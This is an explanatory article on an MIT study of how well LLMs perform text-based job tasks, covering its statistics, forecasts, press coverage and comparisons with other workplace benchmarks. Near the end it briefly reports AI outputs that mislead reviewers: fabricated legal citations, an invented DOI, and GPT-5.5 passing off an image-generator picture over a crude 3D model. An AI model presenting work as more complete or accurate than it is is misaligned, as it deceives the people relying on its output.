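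The pooled 60% reasonably summarizes what 41 varied models could do, which suits a study of how performance changes with model size and age. It is less suitable for judging what an employer would get from an LLM, since no employer would spread its work evenly over 41 models, half of them small. The bottom row is closer to a realistic choice, but it still groups GPT-5 with Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker open model, and includes nothing newer than August 2025.

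## How quality varied by task, occupation and model

The most capable models produced usable work about two-thirds of the time. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, points out that we can't tell from this average whether the models handled some tasks well every time and others poorly, or succeeded at any given task only some of the time. If the good and bad answers came from recognizably different tasks, an employer could give the AI only the tasks it does well.

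Mertens and colleagues found that the scores varied with the length of the task, the type of job and the model, but none of these came close to separating the good answers from the bad ones.

### Task length

To relate quality to length, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic model, a standard formula for outcomes that either happen or don't. It works in log-odds because a straight line in log-odds never predicts a success rate below 0% or above 100%. For the July ratings, with T as the number of minutes a human would need, the log-odds are:

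- 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T) for a score of 7 or higher
- 0.57 − 0.26 × log₁₀(T) for a score of 8 or higher
- −0.52 − 0.21 × log₁₀(T) for a score of 9

The first number sets the height of the curve, and the second is how much the log-odds fall when a task takes ten times as long. For a task of 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, the base-10 logarithm is about 2.22, so the log-odds of an acceptable answer are 1.02 − 0.27 × 2.22 = 0.42. The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.42), or about 60%.

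| Human time | 7 or higher | 8 or higher | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 2.75 hours | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| 27.5 hours | 54% | 43% | 23% |

*Calculated from the July curves.*

The longest task in the table takes 330 times as long as the shortest, but its acceptance rate is only 16 percentage points lower. The share of superior answers falls by less, 11 points, but this is a larger proportional drop: nearly a third, compared with less than a quarter for acceptable answers.

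Length alone may matter even less than this. When Mertens and colleagues adjusted for differences between occupations, models or raters, the slope at the minimum bar flattened from −0.27 to between −0.25 and −0.17.

The study offers one possible explanation of what the slope measures. Some tasks are chains of steps that all have to be right. In the restaurant bill, for example, a wrong price for the calamari also makes the subtotal, the tax and the total wrong. If the number of such steps grows in proportion to T^γ, where T is the task's length, and the number a model can complete before its first fatal mistake varies between attempts with a spread of σ, then the slope is −γ/σ. Under this explanation, a flat curve means that longer tasks don't have much longer chains, or that the number of steps a model completes before a fatal mistake varies widely between attempts.

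Short chains of dependent steps seem plausible for a lot of office work. Twelve slides take longer to prepare than one, but a poor budget slide doesn't ruin the slide about testing. Mertens and colleagues' results do not depend on this explanation.

The survey design may also have understated how much quality declines as tasks get longer. Each task's duration is one rater's estimate, and errors in those estimates blur the difference between short and long tasks. The 700-word limit had a similar effect, because a model could answer a week-long assignment with an outline. The true decline is probably steeper than the measured one, though it's hard to say by how much.

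A task's length barely helps predict whether a particular answer will be good. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues report a pseudo-R² of 0.0085 for their statistical model at the minimum bar. This measure of fit is 0 if a formula does no better than assigning every answer the same chance of success, and 1 if it predicts every result. Some of the unexplained variation comes from some raters being stricter than others. Each AI model answered an instance only once, so the study cannot settle which of Thompson's two possibilities is right. Either way, an employer couldn't use length to sort the reliable tasks from the unreliable ones.

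### Occupations

O\*NET groups its occupations into job families, such as Management or Healthcare Support. In the July version, the acceptance rate ranged from 49.8% for Legal to 69.0% for Installation, Maintenance and Repair. In log-odds, that gap is as large as the predicted difference between two tasks when one takes about a thousand times as long as the other, so job family predicted quality better than task length did.

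LLMs did better at repair work than at law, but they didn't repair anything, because the screening left only instances that text could answer. In one example from the screening prompt, a request to send an email invitation fails because an LLM can write the email but can't send it. A repair technician's remaining tasks are ones like explaining a fault or writing up a job, so the 69.0% doesn't measure how well an LLM could fix machines.

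Much of a lawyer's work is reading and writing, so the legal instances were probably closer to the core of the job. They were probably also harder, because the researchers told GPT-5 to match the difficulty to the education and training each occupation requires. Legal workers may also rate more strictly. The ratings can't separate these explanations, because people rated only work from their own occupation.

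The April results by family show a similar divide. The text tasks of construction workers (71.0%) and transportation workers (70.6%) scored near the top, while those of scientists (51.8%), managers (52.7%), and architects and engineers (52.8%) scored near the bottom. Healthcare practitioners' tasks were an exception among the professions, at 65.9%.

Some of these figures rest on very few ratings. In April, Installation, Maintenance and Repair had a rate of 72.5%, based on 120 ratings of only 24 task instances. Legal had a rate of 46.8%, based on 250 ratings. As the sample grew, both rates moved toward the average and the gap between them shrank from 26 points to 19, as one would expect if small samples had exaggerated the extremes. Murray's article on the July version gives "more than 70%" for the repair family, which fits the April figure but not the July one.

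The effect of task length also varied by job family. In July, about half of the families had a statistically significant decline, of between 3.5 and 9.7 points for a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero in the others. In April they had singled out personal care and service as a notable exception, with a slope of −0.93, or a drop of about 22 points. The steepest significant slope in July was −0.39, so the exception seems to have largely disappeared with more data.

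The results by family show only how often answers met the minimum bar. A family with a low acceptance rate could still have a large share of superior answers if the AI tended to do that work either very well or badly. Legal work might fit this pattern, but the published rates don't show whether it does.

### Larger and newer models

Mertens and colleagues found that larger models and newer models improve output in different ways. In July, the slope was −0.32 for large models and −0.23 for small ones, so the advantage of size was greatest on short tasks. Models from 2025 and models from 2023–24 had almost identical slopes (−0.27 and −0.28), so the newer models were better by about the same amount at every task length.

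The April coefficients give a sense of the size of these differences:

| Human time | Small models | Large models | Gain from size | 2023–24 models | 2025 models | Gain from newness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 65% | 75% | 11 points | 67% | 73% | 7 points |
| 2.5 hours | 56% | 64% | 9 points | 56% | 63% | 8 points |
| 24 hours | 49% | 56% | 7 points | 48% | 56% | 8 points |

*Acceptance rates calculated from the April curves. Gains may differ from the displayed rates by a point because of rounding.*

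The pattern is stronger for superior work. On a five-minute task, large models had a 38% chance of scoring a 9 and small ones 26%. On a 24-hour task, the figures were 23% and 20%. The advantage of large models was therefore 12 percentage points on the short task but only 3 on the long one.

Newer models are often larger, but both differences remained when Mertens and colleagues estimated the two effects together. Newer models must therefore have gained from something besides size, presumably better training, but the survey wasn't designed to identify it. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks are harder to improve on.

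### The forecasts for 2029 and 2030

To measure the speed of progress, Mertens and colleagues used only frontier models, the best-performing ones of each period from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. They added the release date to the formula, which gives these log-odds of a score of 7 or higher in the July data:

0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(T) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

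For a 90-minute task, the first two terms add up to −0.16. A model from the second quarter of 2024 came out about 1.4 years after January 2023, so its log-odds are −0.16 + 0.411 × 1.4 = 0.41, or a 60% chance of success. The same calculation gives 71% for the third quarter of 2025 and 94% for the start of 2030.

The formula raises the log-odds of success by the same amount every year, so the success rate grows more slowly as fewer failures remain. It rose by about nine percentage points a year between 2024 and 2025, but the formula predicts a gain of only three points during 2029. About one answer in 16 would still need edits or a redo at the start of 2030. Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect performance to take years longer, which matters most in work that tolerates few errors.

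The two versions of the study published these projections for most text-based tasks, with the range depending on the length of the task:

| Version | Date | At least minimally sufficient | At least average quality | Superior quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 2029 | 80–95% | – | – |
| July | 2030 | 88–97% | 85–96% | 78–91% |

The July forecast is higher than the April one mostly because of its extra year. For a 90-minute task at the start of 2029, the April formula gives 89% and the July formula 91%. The yearly gain was slightly larger in the July data (0.411 against 0.369), which matters more for long tasks.

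Although the headline forecast is about "minimally sufficient" work, the projections for higher quality imply that most AI answers in 2030 would score a 9, meaning they would be better than an average worker's. If the ends of each range refer to the same tasks, only 1% to 3% of answers would score exactly 7, the minimally sufficient score, compared with 10.3% in the pooled July ratings.

Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound because they assume that progress continues at its recent pace. They give several reasons why it might not:

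- Developers have already increased the computing power behind frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive.
- Improvements in algorithms may be slowing.
- Physical limits may hold back further advances in hardware.

These are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but "upper bound" is too strong, because the calculation doesn't rule out faster progress, for example from a new training method. "What happens if the trend continues" would be more accurate.

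The trend comes from models released over little more than a year, and the forecast extends it by more than four years. Mertens and colleagues fitted a different type of curve to the April data and got similar results, but they warn that the choice of curve matters most near 100%, where the forecasts are.

The formula also assumes that success rates can approach 100%, which may be impossible with human raters. The study didn't test how often the same raters would accept experienced workers' answers. If they would accept only 85%, then either they will accept AI work more often than human work, or AI success rates will level off below the forecast 94%.

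### Whether superior work is improving faster

In the July version, Mertens and colleagues also report that progress is faster at higher levels of quality. Whether that's right depends on how one measures progress:

| Measure of progress | At least minimally sufficient | Superior quality |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the length of feasible tasks to double | 2.7 months | 1.6 months |
| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.19–2.76 years | 3.16–4.51 years |

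A "feasible" task here is one that a model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. "Failure" means falling short of the standard being applied, so an answer that scores 8 counts as a failure in the superior column. Superior work improved faster when measured by feasible tasks but more slowly when measured by failures.

The doubling time depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of an acceptable answer by 0.308 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.093. Frontier models gain 0.411 a year, so they make up that loss in 0.093 ÷ 0.411 = 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues estimated a steeper slope, −1.08, from data on research and software tasks collected by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. With that slope and the same yearly gain, the doubling time would be nine and a half months.

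A flat curve can also make the length of feasible tasks almost meaningless. In the pooled July curves, the 41 models reach a 50% success rate at about 100 hours for minimally sufficient work, 2.6 hours for average quality and a fifth of a second for superior quality. The last figure is shorter than any job task because the curve for superior work is so low and flat that it reaches 50% only when extended far beyond the data. A small rise in such a curve moves the 50% point a very long way, which is why the doubling time is so short.

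The low curve for superior work also explains why its failures halve slowly. About three-quarters of answers to a 24-hour task fall short of superior quality, while a little under half fall short of the minimum. Raising either success rate by ten percentage points removes about an eighth of the failures to reach superior quality and more than a fifth of the failures to reach the minimum. Because the curve for superior work is also flat, the same improvement still produces a fast doubling time.

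Mertens and colleagues prefer to track changes in success rates rather than changes in task length because success rates are a simpler measure. They report gains of 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year at the minimum bar. They don't give a matching figure for superior work, but combining its halving times with the pooled curves suggests about 11 to 13 points a year.

Comparing older and newer models in the April data supports the same conclusion. For a task of two and a half hours, 2025 models were ahead of 2023–24 models by 0.32 in log-odds at the minimum bar, 0.37 at average quality and 0.39 at superior quality. These differences are modest and the estimates are imprecise, so the 1.6-month doubling time greatly exaggerates how much faster superior work improved. But the models do seem to have improved at least as quickly at producing excellent answers as acceptable ones.

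## How the press arrived at the "disenchanted intern"

On April 3, 2026, the day after MIT announced the study, Fortune published an article about it by Tristan Bove. Bove wrote that in most cases current models perform like "a disenchanted intern", who meets minimum benchmarks but struggles to produce quality work unless a human refines it. The comparison is Bove's and does not appear in the paper.

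Fortune printed "disenchanted intern", though some readers may know the phrase as "disappointed intern". A copy of the article on QOSHE, a site that collects columns from other outlets, uses the same adjective but has slightly different grammar in that sentence, apparently from an earlier draft. Startup Fortune, a separate website, changed the phrase to "disinterested intern" in its retelling. The adjectives mean different things, but they all suggest that the intern could do better with more enthusiasm.

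One of the article's two headlines ends "Most of the time AI is still just 'minimally sufficient'". This claim is bolder than the intern comparison because it is numerical, and it is wrong. Only about 11% of the April answers scored exactly 7, the minimally sufficient score. The same headline includes the claim that MIT "created duplicate AI workers", which makes the experiment, a set of short written answers, sound more elaborate than it was.

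### Fortune's claims and the April paper

The trouble most likely started when Fortune reported that models "scored a 7 in roughly 65% of tasks," leaving out "or higher." In the paper by Mertens and colleagues, that rate applies to frontier models in the third quarter of 2025, on tasks that would take a human three to four hours.

Leaving out "or higher" changes the meaning of the result. If 65% of the answers had scored exactly 7, most AI work would have been barely adequate, and the comparison to a disenchanted intern would have been fair. Omitting the type of model and the length of the task matters less, since the rate across all models and task lengths was 60%.

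The intern comparison also doesn't match Fortune's own account of the scale. The article correctly explains that work rated 7 is useful as is and requires no edits. But the intern's work needs "a human hand to refine its output", which would put it between 4 and 6. The comparison combines the modest quality of a 7 with the editing needs of a 5 or 6, so a reader could easily conclude that even the accepted answers needed fixing.

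Fortune also misreported the role of time when it wrote that the chance of a "superior" score never exceeded 50%, "regardless of how much time an AI model had to complete a task". This suggests that more time wouldn't have raised the chance above 50%, but the study didn't test that, because the researchers didn't vary how much time the models had. The horizontal axis of their chart shows how long a human would need, so the finding is that superior answers were in the minority even on short tasks. The April curve for superior work gives log-odds of −0.56 − 0.23 × log₁₀(minutes), which is a probability of about 33% for a five-minute task and 21% for a forty-hour one.

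Fortune concluded from this that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job requires "multiple steps, creativity, or precision". That conclusion counts every score below 9 as a failure, even though an 8 means the answer was as good as an average worker's.

The survey didn't measure steps, creativity or precision separately either. Its closest measure of complexity is task length, and even long tasks were likely to meet the minimum standard. The pooled April curve for a score of 7 or higher, 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(minutes), stays above even odds until a task would take a human roughly 55 hours. As for creativity, raters accepted 55.2% of the answers in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, according to Mertens and colleagues, which is below average but still a majority.

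Fortune also wrote that the researchers had analyzed performance on "more than 11,000" tasks. That is the size of the survey pool, and the April results cover just over 3,000 of those tasks. The mistake is understandable because Mertens and colleagues write, in describing their data, that they evaluated LLMs on more than 11,000 tasks, though their abstract has the right number. A reader could also have caught the mistake from the number of ratings. The design called for ten per task, so 11,536 tasks would have needed about 115,000, but the April version had 17,205.

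Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) gives a similar impression. It correctly reports that the researchers identified 11,500 tasks, but then implies that the models answered all of them. Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work* gives the correct number of tasks answered, over 3,000.

Several of Fortune's other claims hold up well:

| Fortune's claim | April version |
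|---|---|
| Lower success rates in legal and IT jobs | 46.8% for Legal and 55.9% for Computer and Mathematical, against 60% overall |
| Higher success rates in construction and maintenance | 71.0% for Construction and Extraction, 72.5% for Installation, Maintenance and Repair |
| Improvement of up to 11 percentage points a year | 8 to 11 percentage points |
| 80% to 95% of text-based tasks at the minimum standard by 2029 | Success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029 |

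Bove specified that the construction and maintenance figures were for text-based tasks, which matters because those jobs are mostly physical. Fortune made a small error in applying the 2029 forecast to "most AI models". Mertens and colleagues based it on frontier models only, and their "most" refers to tasks.

Fortune was more pessimistic than the paper in one respect, writing that it "remains unknown" whether AI will ever reach excellent performance. Mertens and colleagues estimated that, if recent trends continue, AI would take several years longer to reach success rates of 80% to 95% at superior quality than at the minimum standard. Fortune's caution is defensible, but its readers wouldn't have known that the researchers had made a projection for superior work.

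### How other outlets framed the study

Most of the other coverage was about how fast AI is improving and mentioned quality only in passing. On April 2, Axios presented the study as a rebuttal to warnings of mass job losses. Its article began by saying that, according to the research, AI won't replace workers "en masse".

Mertens and colleagues measured performance on tasks and did not forecast employment. They also wrote that the gradual pattern does not mean workers "will be insulated from AI automation effects".

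Axios relied on the rising-tide finding, the increase from 50% to 65%, and the success rates by job family. It added its own explanations for the differences between jobs, suggesting that legal work scored lowest because it needs "precision, judgment and strategic guidance". That may be true, but the survey didn't test it. Axios covered quality better than Fortune did, warning that "good enough" isn't the same as reliable. That is a sensible reading of a study in which 40% of the answers fell short.

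ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), also from April 2, drew on the rising-tide finding and the forecast for 2029 to describe a slower shift that would give workers "more time to adapt". The idea comes fairly directly from the paper, where Mertens and colleagues write that gradual change may give workers more time to adjust, but say in the same sentence that it is "not inherently protective". They also warn that a rising tide could be quite disruptive if it rises quickly.

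The story became less accurate as it passed from one outlet to the next. Startup Fortune's *MIT Research* (2026), a different article from the one with the "disinterested intern", retold ZDNET's report a day later. It said AI would *reach* minimally sufficient performance on most text-based tasks by around 2029, "within about five years". But 2029 was only about three years away. And 60% of the answers in the study had already met that standard, so the article had turned a measurement of existing models into a prediction about future ones. It also emphasized the modest label by calling the technology "minimally sufficient, not brilliant".

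Two days after Bove's article, Fortune published a second on the subject, Lichtenberg's *AI angst mutates into 'FOBO'* (2026), about the "fear of becoming obsolete." Lichtenberg describes the fear as pointing in roughly the right direction and the study as a reason to expect a longer timeline. Allwork.Space's *FOBO is spreading at work* (2026) reproduces the passage.

Within one weekend, Fortune gave its readers two reasons to be calmer about AI. Bove's was that AI's work isn't very good, and Lichtenberg's was that the change is gradual. The paper supports Lichtenberg's reason better. But he also called the advance "serious and accelerating", in a sentence that MIT News excerpted, while Mertens and colleagues fitted a steady trend to the data and did not report any acceleration.

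Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the same rising-tide finding as a warning. "Don't let gradual fool you," he wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026). He focused on the speed of progress, noting that in little more than a year, frontier models had gone from a 50% success rate on tasks that take three to four hours to the same rate on tasks that take a week. He thought continued progress of this kind would be hard to reconcile with a stable economy.

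This reading also fits the paper, since progress can be both gradual and fast. But Clark wrote in the newsletter's heading that the rising tide "is going to" produce good enough AI for most text-based tasks by 2029, and left out that Mertens and colleagues call their forecast an upper bound and give reasons why progress might slow down.

Clark also said the survey validated the broad trends that METR had found, which is half right. Both groups found that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every few months, but they disagree about the shape of the curve, and that disagreement is the paper's main point.

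Clark and Axios drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same result. A flat curve that rises steadily gives workers some warning, but it also means that few text-based tasks are out of AI's reach for long. Which point each emphasized depended on what they were arguing against. Neither conclusion requires knowing how many of the accepted answers were average or superior, and neither Axios nor Clark reported that number.

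### MIT's part in the framing

The emphasis on minimal quality began with MIT's announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, which left out the average quality level. ZDNET repeated the announcement's figures for minimally sufficient and superior work and kept the word "only" before the 26%, according to *New MIT jobs report*, Briefly's summary of the ZDNET article.

The missing figure, the share of answers that scored 8 or higher, was also hard to find in the paper. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues' abstract mentions the minimally sufficient and superior levels but not the average one. Their table of summary statistics gives the acceptance rate and the mean score but not this share. A reporter on a deadline would have had to read it off the middle curve of a chart. That is a reasonable excuse for not reporting that about half of the answers were of at least average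 quality, but a weaker one for writing "scored a 7", because the paper repeatedly defines success as a score of 7 or higher.

FutureTech then reposted the opening paragraphs of the Axios, ZDNET, Fortune and Startup Fortune articles on its website, with links to the rest. The Fortune excerpt includes the "minimally sufficient" headline and the first three paragraphs, and ends just before the sentence about the intern. The cutoff probably wasn't deliberate, since the other excerpts are just as short. But the group reposted a headline that contradicts its own data without comment.

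MIT was more consistent about the pace of change. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy called the rising tide "ultimately good news" because it gives governments, workers and firms time to adapt. This description and ZDNET's coverage are both more reassuring than the paper, which presents the extra time only as a possibility.

Coverage of the July version still focused on the minimum. Murray mentions that raters could judge an answer minimally sufficient, average or better than average, but gives success rates only for the minimum. By then the researchers had published the share rated at least average, so it was no longer hard to find.

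### How well the intern fits

The comparison is right about the need for review. A sensible manager reads an intern's report before sending it to a client, and the same caution makes sense for a system whose answers needed at least an edit 40% of the time. The comparison is also easy to remember, and it conveys that caution to people who will never look at a nine-point scale. It's decent advice for someone about to let an LLM answer customers unsupervised.

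The phrase "disenchanted intern" understates the quality of the models' work. Raters judged about half of the April answers to be at least as good as an average worker's, and about a quarter to be superior, which would probably be a strong result for an intern.

Bove presented the "disenchanted intern" as a summary of the study's results, but in the study superior answers outnumbered minimally sufficient ones by more than two to one. The raters may have been too generous.

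The comparison also leaves out how uneven the work was. Someone who does the bare minimum is predictable, but even the large models from 2025 produced many superior answers along with many that needed fixing.

The paper's examples show that answers can go wrong in very different ways. The hotel schedule that a rater disliked resembles a bored intern's work because it leaves the manager to confirm that it follows the rules. The faulty restaurant bill, however, looks like the work of a conscientious person, since everything in it is right except the calamari.

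Some of the failures Fortune lists from outside the study are closer to the restaurant bill. One law firm apologized after fake AI-generated citations turned up in a bankruptcy filing. An invented citation makes a document seem better researched than it is, so it doesn't look like a lack of effort. A manager who expects a disenchanted intern will look for careless work and could approve a polished page with a serious error in it.

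## How AI work fares under stricter tests of quality

An MIT rater could give a high score to a polished answer with a mistake in it, partly because there was no professional's answer to compare it with. Other researchers have tested AI work in ways that make mistakes harder to miss. Some compared it with a professional's version of the same job, and others gave it to people who would have to use it. Depending on the test, the best models met the standard on between 0% and about 71% of tasks.

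### Comparing AI work with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025) consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with 14 years of experience on average based the tasks on real pieces of their own work. A typical task comes with reference files, requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file, and would take an expert about seven hours.

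For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by an AI and by a professional, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model, so one harsh grader mattered much less than in the MIT study, where only one person rated each answer. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's work occasionally identified it by name.

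In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. Arora calls this a "win rate", but it presumably includes ties, as the earlier figure does. When ties count, two equally good professionals would each score above 50% against the other, so Opus 4.1 was further from parity than 47.6% suggests.

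A later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026 with a score of 1890. The score compares models with each other, so it does not measure how often Opus 4.8 matched a professional.

GDPval's bar is different from a 7 on the MIT scale and not always higher. A slide deck can lose to an excellent one and still be good enough to send, or beat a poor one without being usable. The closest MIT equivalent is an 8, the score for average-worker quality. The MIT study's large models from 2025, which include Opus 4.1, scored at least 8 about 56% of the time on a two-and-a-half-hour task. Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval isn't much lower, considering that it was compared with very experienced professionals and had to produce finished files. This is mildly reassuring about the MIT raters. But Opus 4.1 was the best model in GDPval's first round,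 so the gap would be wider for a typical large model.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) has a similar standard, but AI agents, which are LLMs that can use software and carry out many steps by themselves, score far lower on it. It has 240 complete freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client ordered. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, plus realistic images of it in two shades of gold. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

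The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed the index with Scale Labs. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

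Some reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. US export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article. The newer figure matches 38 successes in all 240 projects, or 15.8%, so the evaluators presumably finished the rest.

The Center for AI Safety describes the bar both as work a paying client would accept and as work at least as good as the professional's. These standards differ slightly, because a client might accept plainer work than the professional's. The share of projects real clients would accept could therefore be somewhat higher than 15.8%.

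### Code that passes tests but not review

Software is unusual in that the same piece of work can be judged by both automatic tests and expert review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects, and an AI solves one if its code passes automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

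The maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

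On this adjusted measure, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment is rough because it uses a rate that is based on 47 changes and could easily be off by ten points. METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty.

Some of the rejected code was only badly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Some of it broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the reported problem. The tests didn't catch these more serious failures, just as checking the subtotals on the restaurant bill didn't catch the wrong price for the calamari.

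Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says developers often write tests to check one specific change, so a different solution that works may fail. METR found little of this in its sample. For 27 of the problems, the maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid change for only one problem.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results don't describe the coding models of late 2026.

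The MIT study didn't measure how often its raters would accept human work. If they had accepted 68% of it, as the code reviewers did, the LLMs' 60% would have been 88% of the human rate. Code review is too different from rating a status report for the 68% to serve as an estimate for the MIT study, but it does show that an acceptance rate well below 100% can be normal for competent people.

### An employer's own standard

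Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch scored AI output against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the AI. The highest-scoring models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

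The April version of the MIT study also reports a figure of 65%, but it measures something different from Epoch's. The MIT figure is the share of the best models' answers, on tasks of three to four hours, that were usable without edits. Epoch's is the average share of requirements that the leading models' output met, and a manager would have rejected or revised all of that output. Much of it would probably have scored between 4 and 6 on the MIT scale, the range for work that is useful with edits.

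A month later, Hong (2026) reported on six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, so whether that analysis was good enough would depend on whether Epoch would otherwise have given the task to a contractor or an employee.

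The failure of all six models on every task is less damning than it sounds. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that have become easy makes sense in a test designed to track progress, but it also makes it more likely that every model will fail every task.

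A perfect score is also a lot to ask of a first draft. Epoch's employees presumably revise their work after comments from colleagues, and some of their drafts might also score below 100%. The 11 tasks all come from one research organization, and many require considerable judgment, so they can't represent office work in general. The test is most useful as evidence of what one real employer would accept, which the MIT raters had to imagine.

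### Which differences explain the scores

| Test | Work | Judges | Bar | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study, July version | Text answers of up to 700 words | One worker per answer | Usable without edits | 60% for 41 models; over 70% for the best ones in the third quarter of 2025, on tasks of about 90 minutes |
| GDPval | Finished files | Experts in the occupation | At least as good as a professional's work | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
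| METR's code review | Fixes to open-source software | Project maintainers | Good enough to add to the project | About half of the fixes that passed automatic tests, relative to human work (models up to September 2025) |
| Epoch AI | Research, design and data tasks | Epoch AI | Every requirement for an employee's work | No tasks; 82% of requirements on average (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | Human evaluators | At least as good as a professional's work | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

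The tests differ in several ways at once, so comparing their overall scores can't show which difference matters most. Some comparisons are more informative because only one or two things differ between the tests.

The type of work matters a great deal. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the RLI. The two tests used nearly the same standard of quality, so most of the gap probably comes from the projects themselves, though the judges and the software available to the model also differed. Freelance projects in animation, architecture or audio require an agent to operate specialized programs and notice when something looks or sounds wrong.

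Project length is a weaker explanation. The median RLI project took a professional 11.5 hours, while the average GDPval task took seven. But within the RLI, success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. This fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that a task's length barely predicts the quality of the answer, though only loosely, because a decline would be hard to detect when nearly all projects fail.

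The MIT study's screening left out most work of this kind, so the RLI's 15.8% is poor evidence that the MIT raters were too generous. The MIT ratings also can't show that an AI agent could deliver a finished animation, because none of the raters saw one.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the request left out some of the context. Because the MIT instances always included the facts, this finding supports the suspicion that they were easier than the same work in an office. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly argue that GDPval and RLI tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole digital profession from start to finish. Epoch's test was closer to real conditions in this respect because the models had to gather some of the context themselves.

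The effect of the quality standard is the easiest to isolate. METR's maintainers reviewed code that had passed the automatic tests and rejected about half of it. The analysis of the data center was good enough for a contractor but not for an employee. A stricter standard can therefore lower a score by tens of points even when the work is the same and the original score was not wrong.

The effect of who judges the work is harder to separate from the effect of a stricter standard, since more experienced judges may also expect more. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so even careful comparisons depend a good deal on opinion.

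AI judges have not solved this problem, because they can be wrong in either direction. The Center for AI Safety built one for the RLI and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human judges gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. But most of the AI judges that Lyu and Thompson tried on the MIT answers were stricter than the workers.

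In one RLI project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the model. Similarly, an MIT rater would have to look up a DOI in a bibliography to discover that it was invented.

None of these tests had more experienced judges rate the MIT answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between MIT's 60% and, for instance, Epoch's result is due to leniency among the MIT raters rather than to MIT's easier tasks and lower bar.

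The age of the models is the one difference that can't explain the lower scores, because Epoch and the Center for AI Safety tested much newer models than the MIT study did, and newer models should score higher. If the trend that Mertens and colleagues found among the best models had continued, about 81% of answers to a 90-minute task would have been acceptable by November 2026. The low scores on Epoch's tasks and on freelance projects don't contradict that estimate, because the work was different and the standard was higher.

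### The newest models

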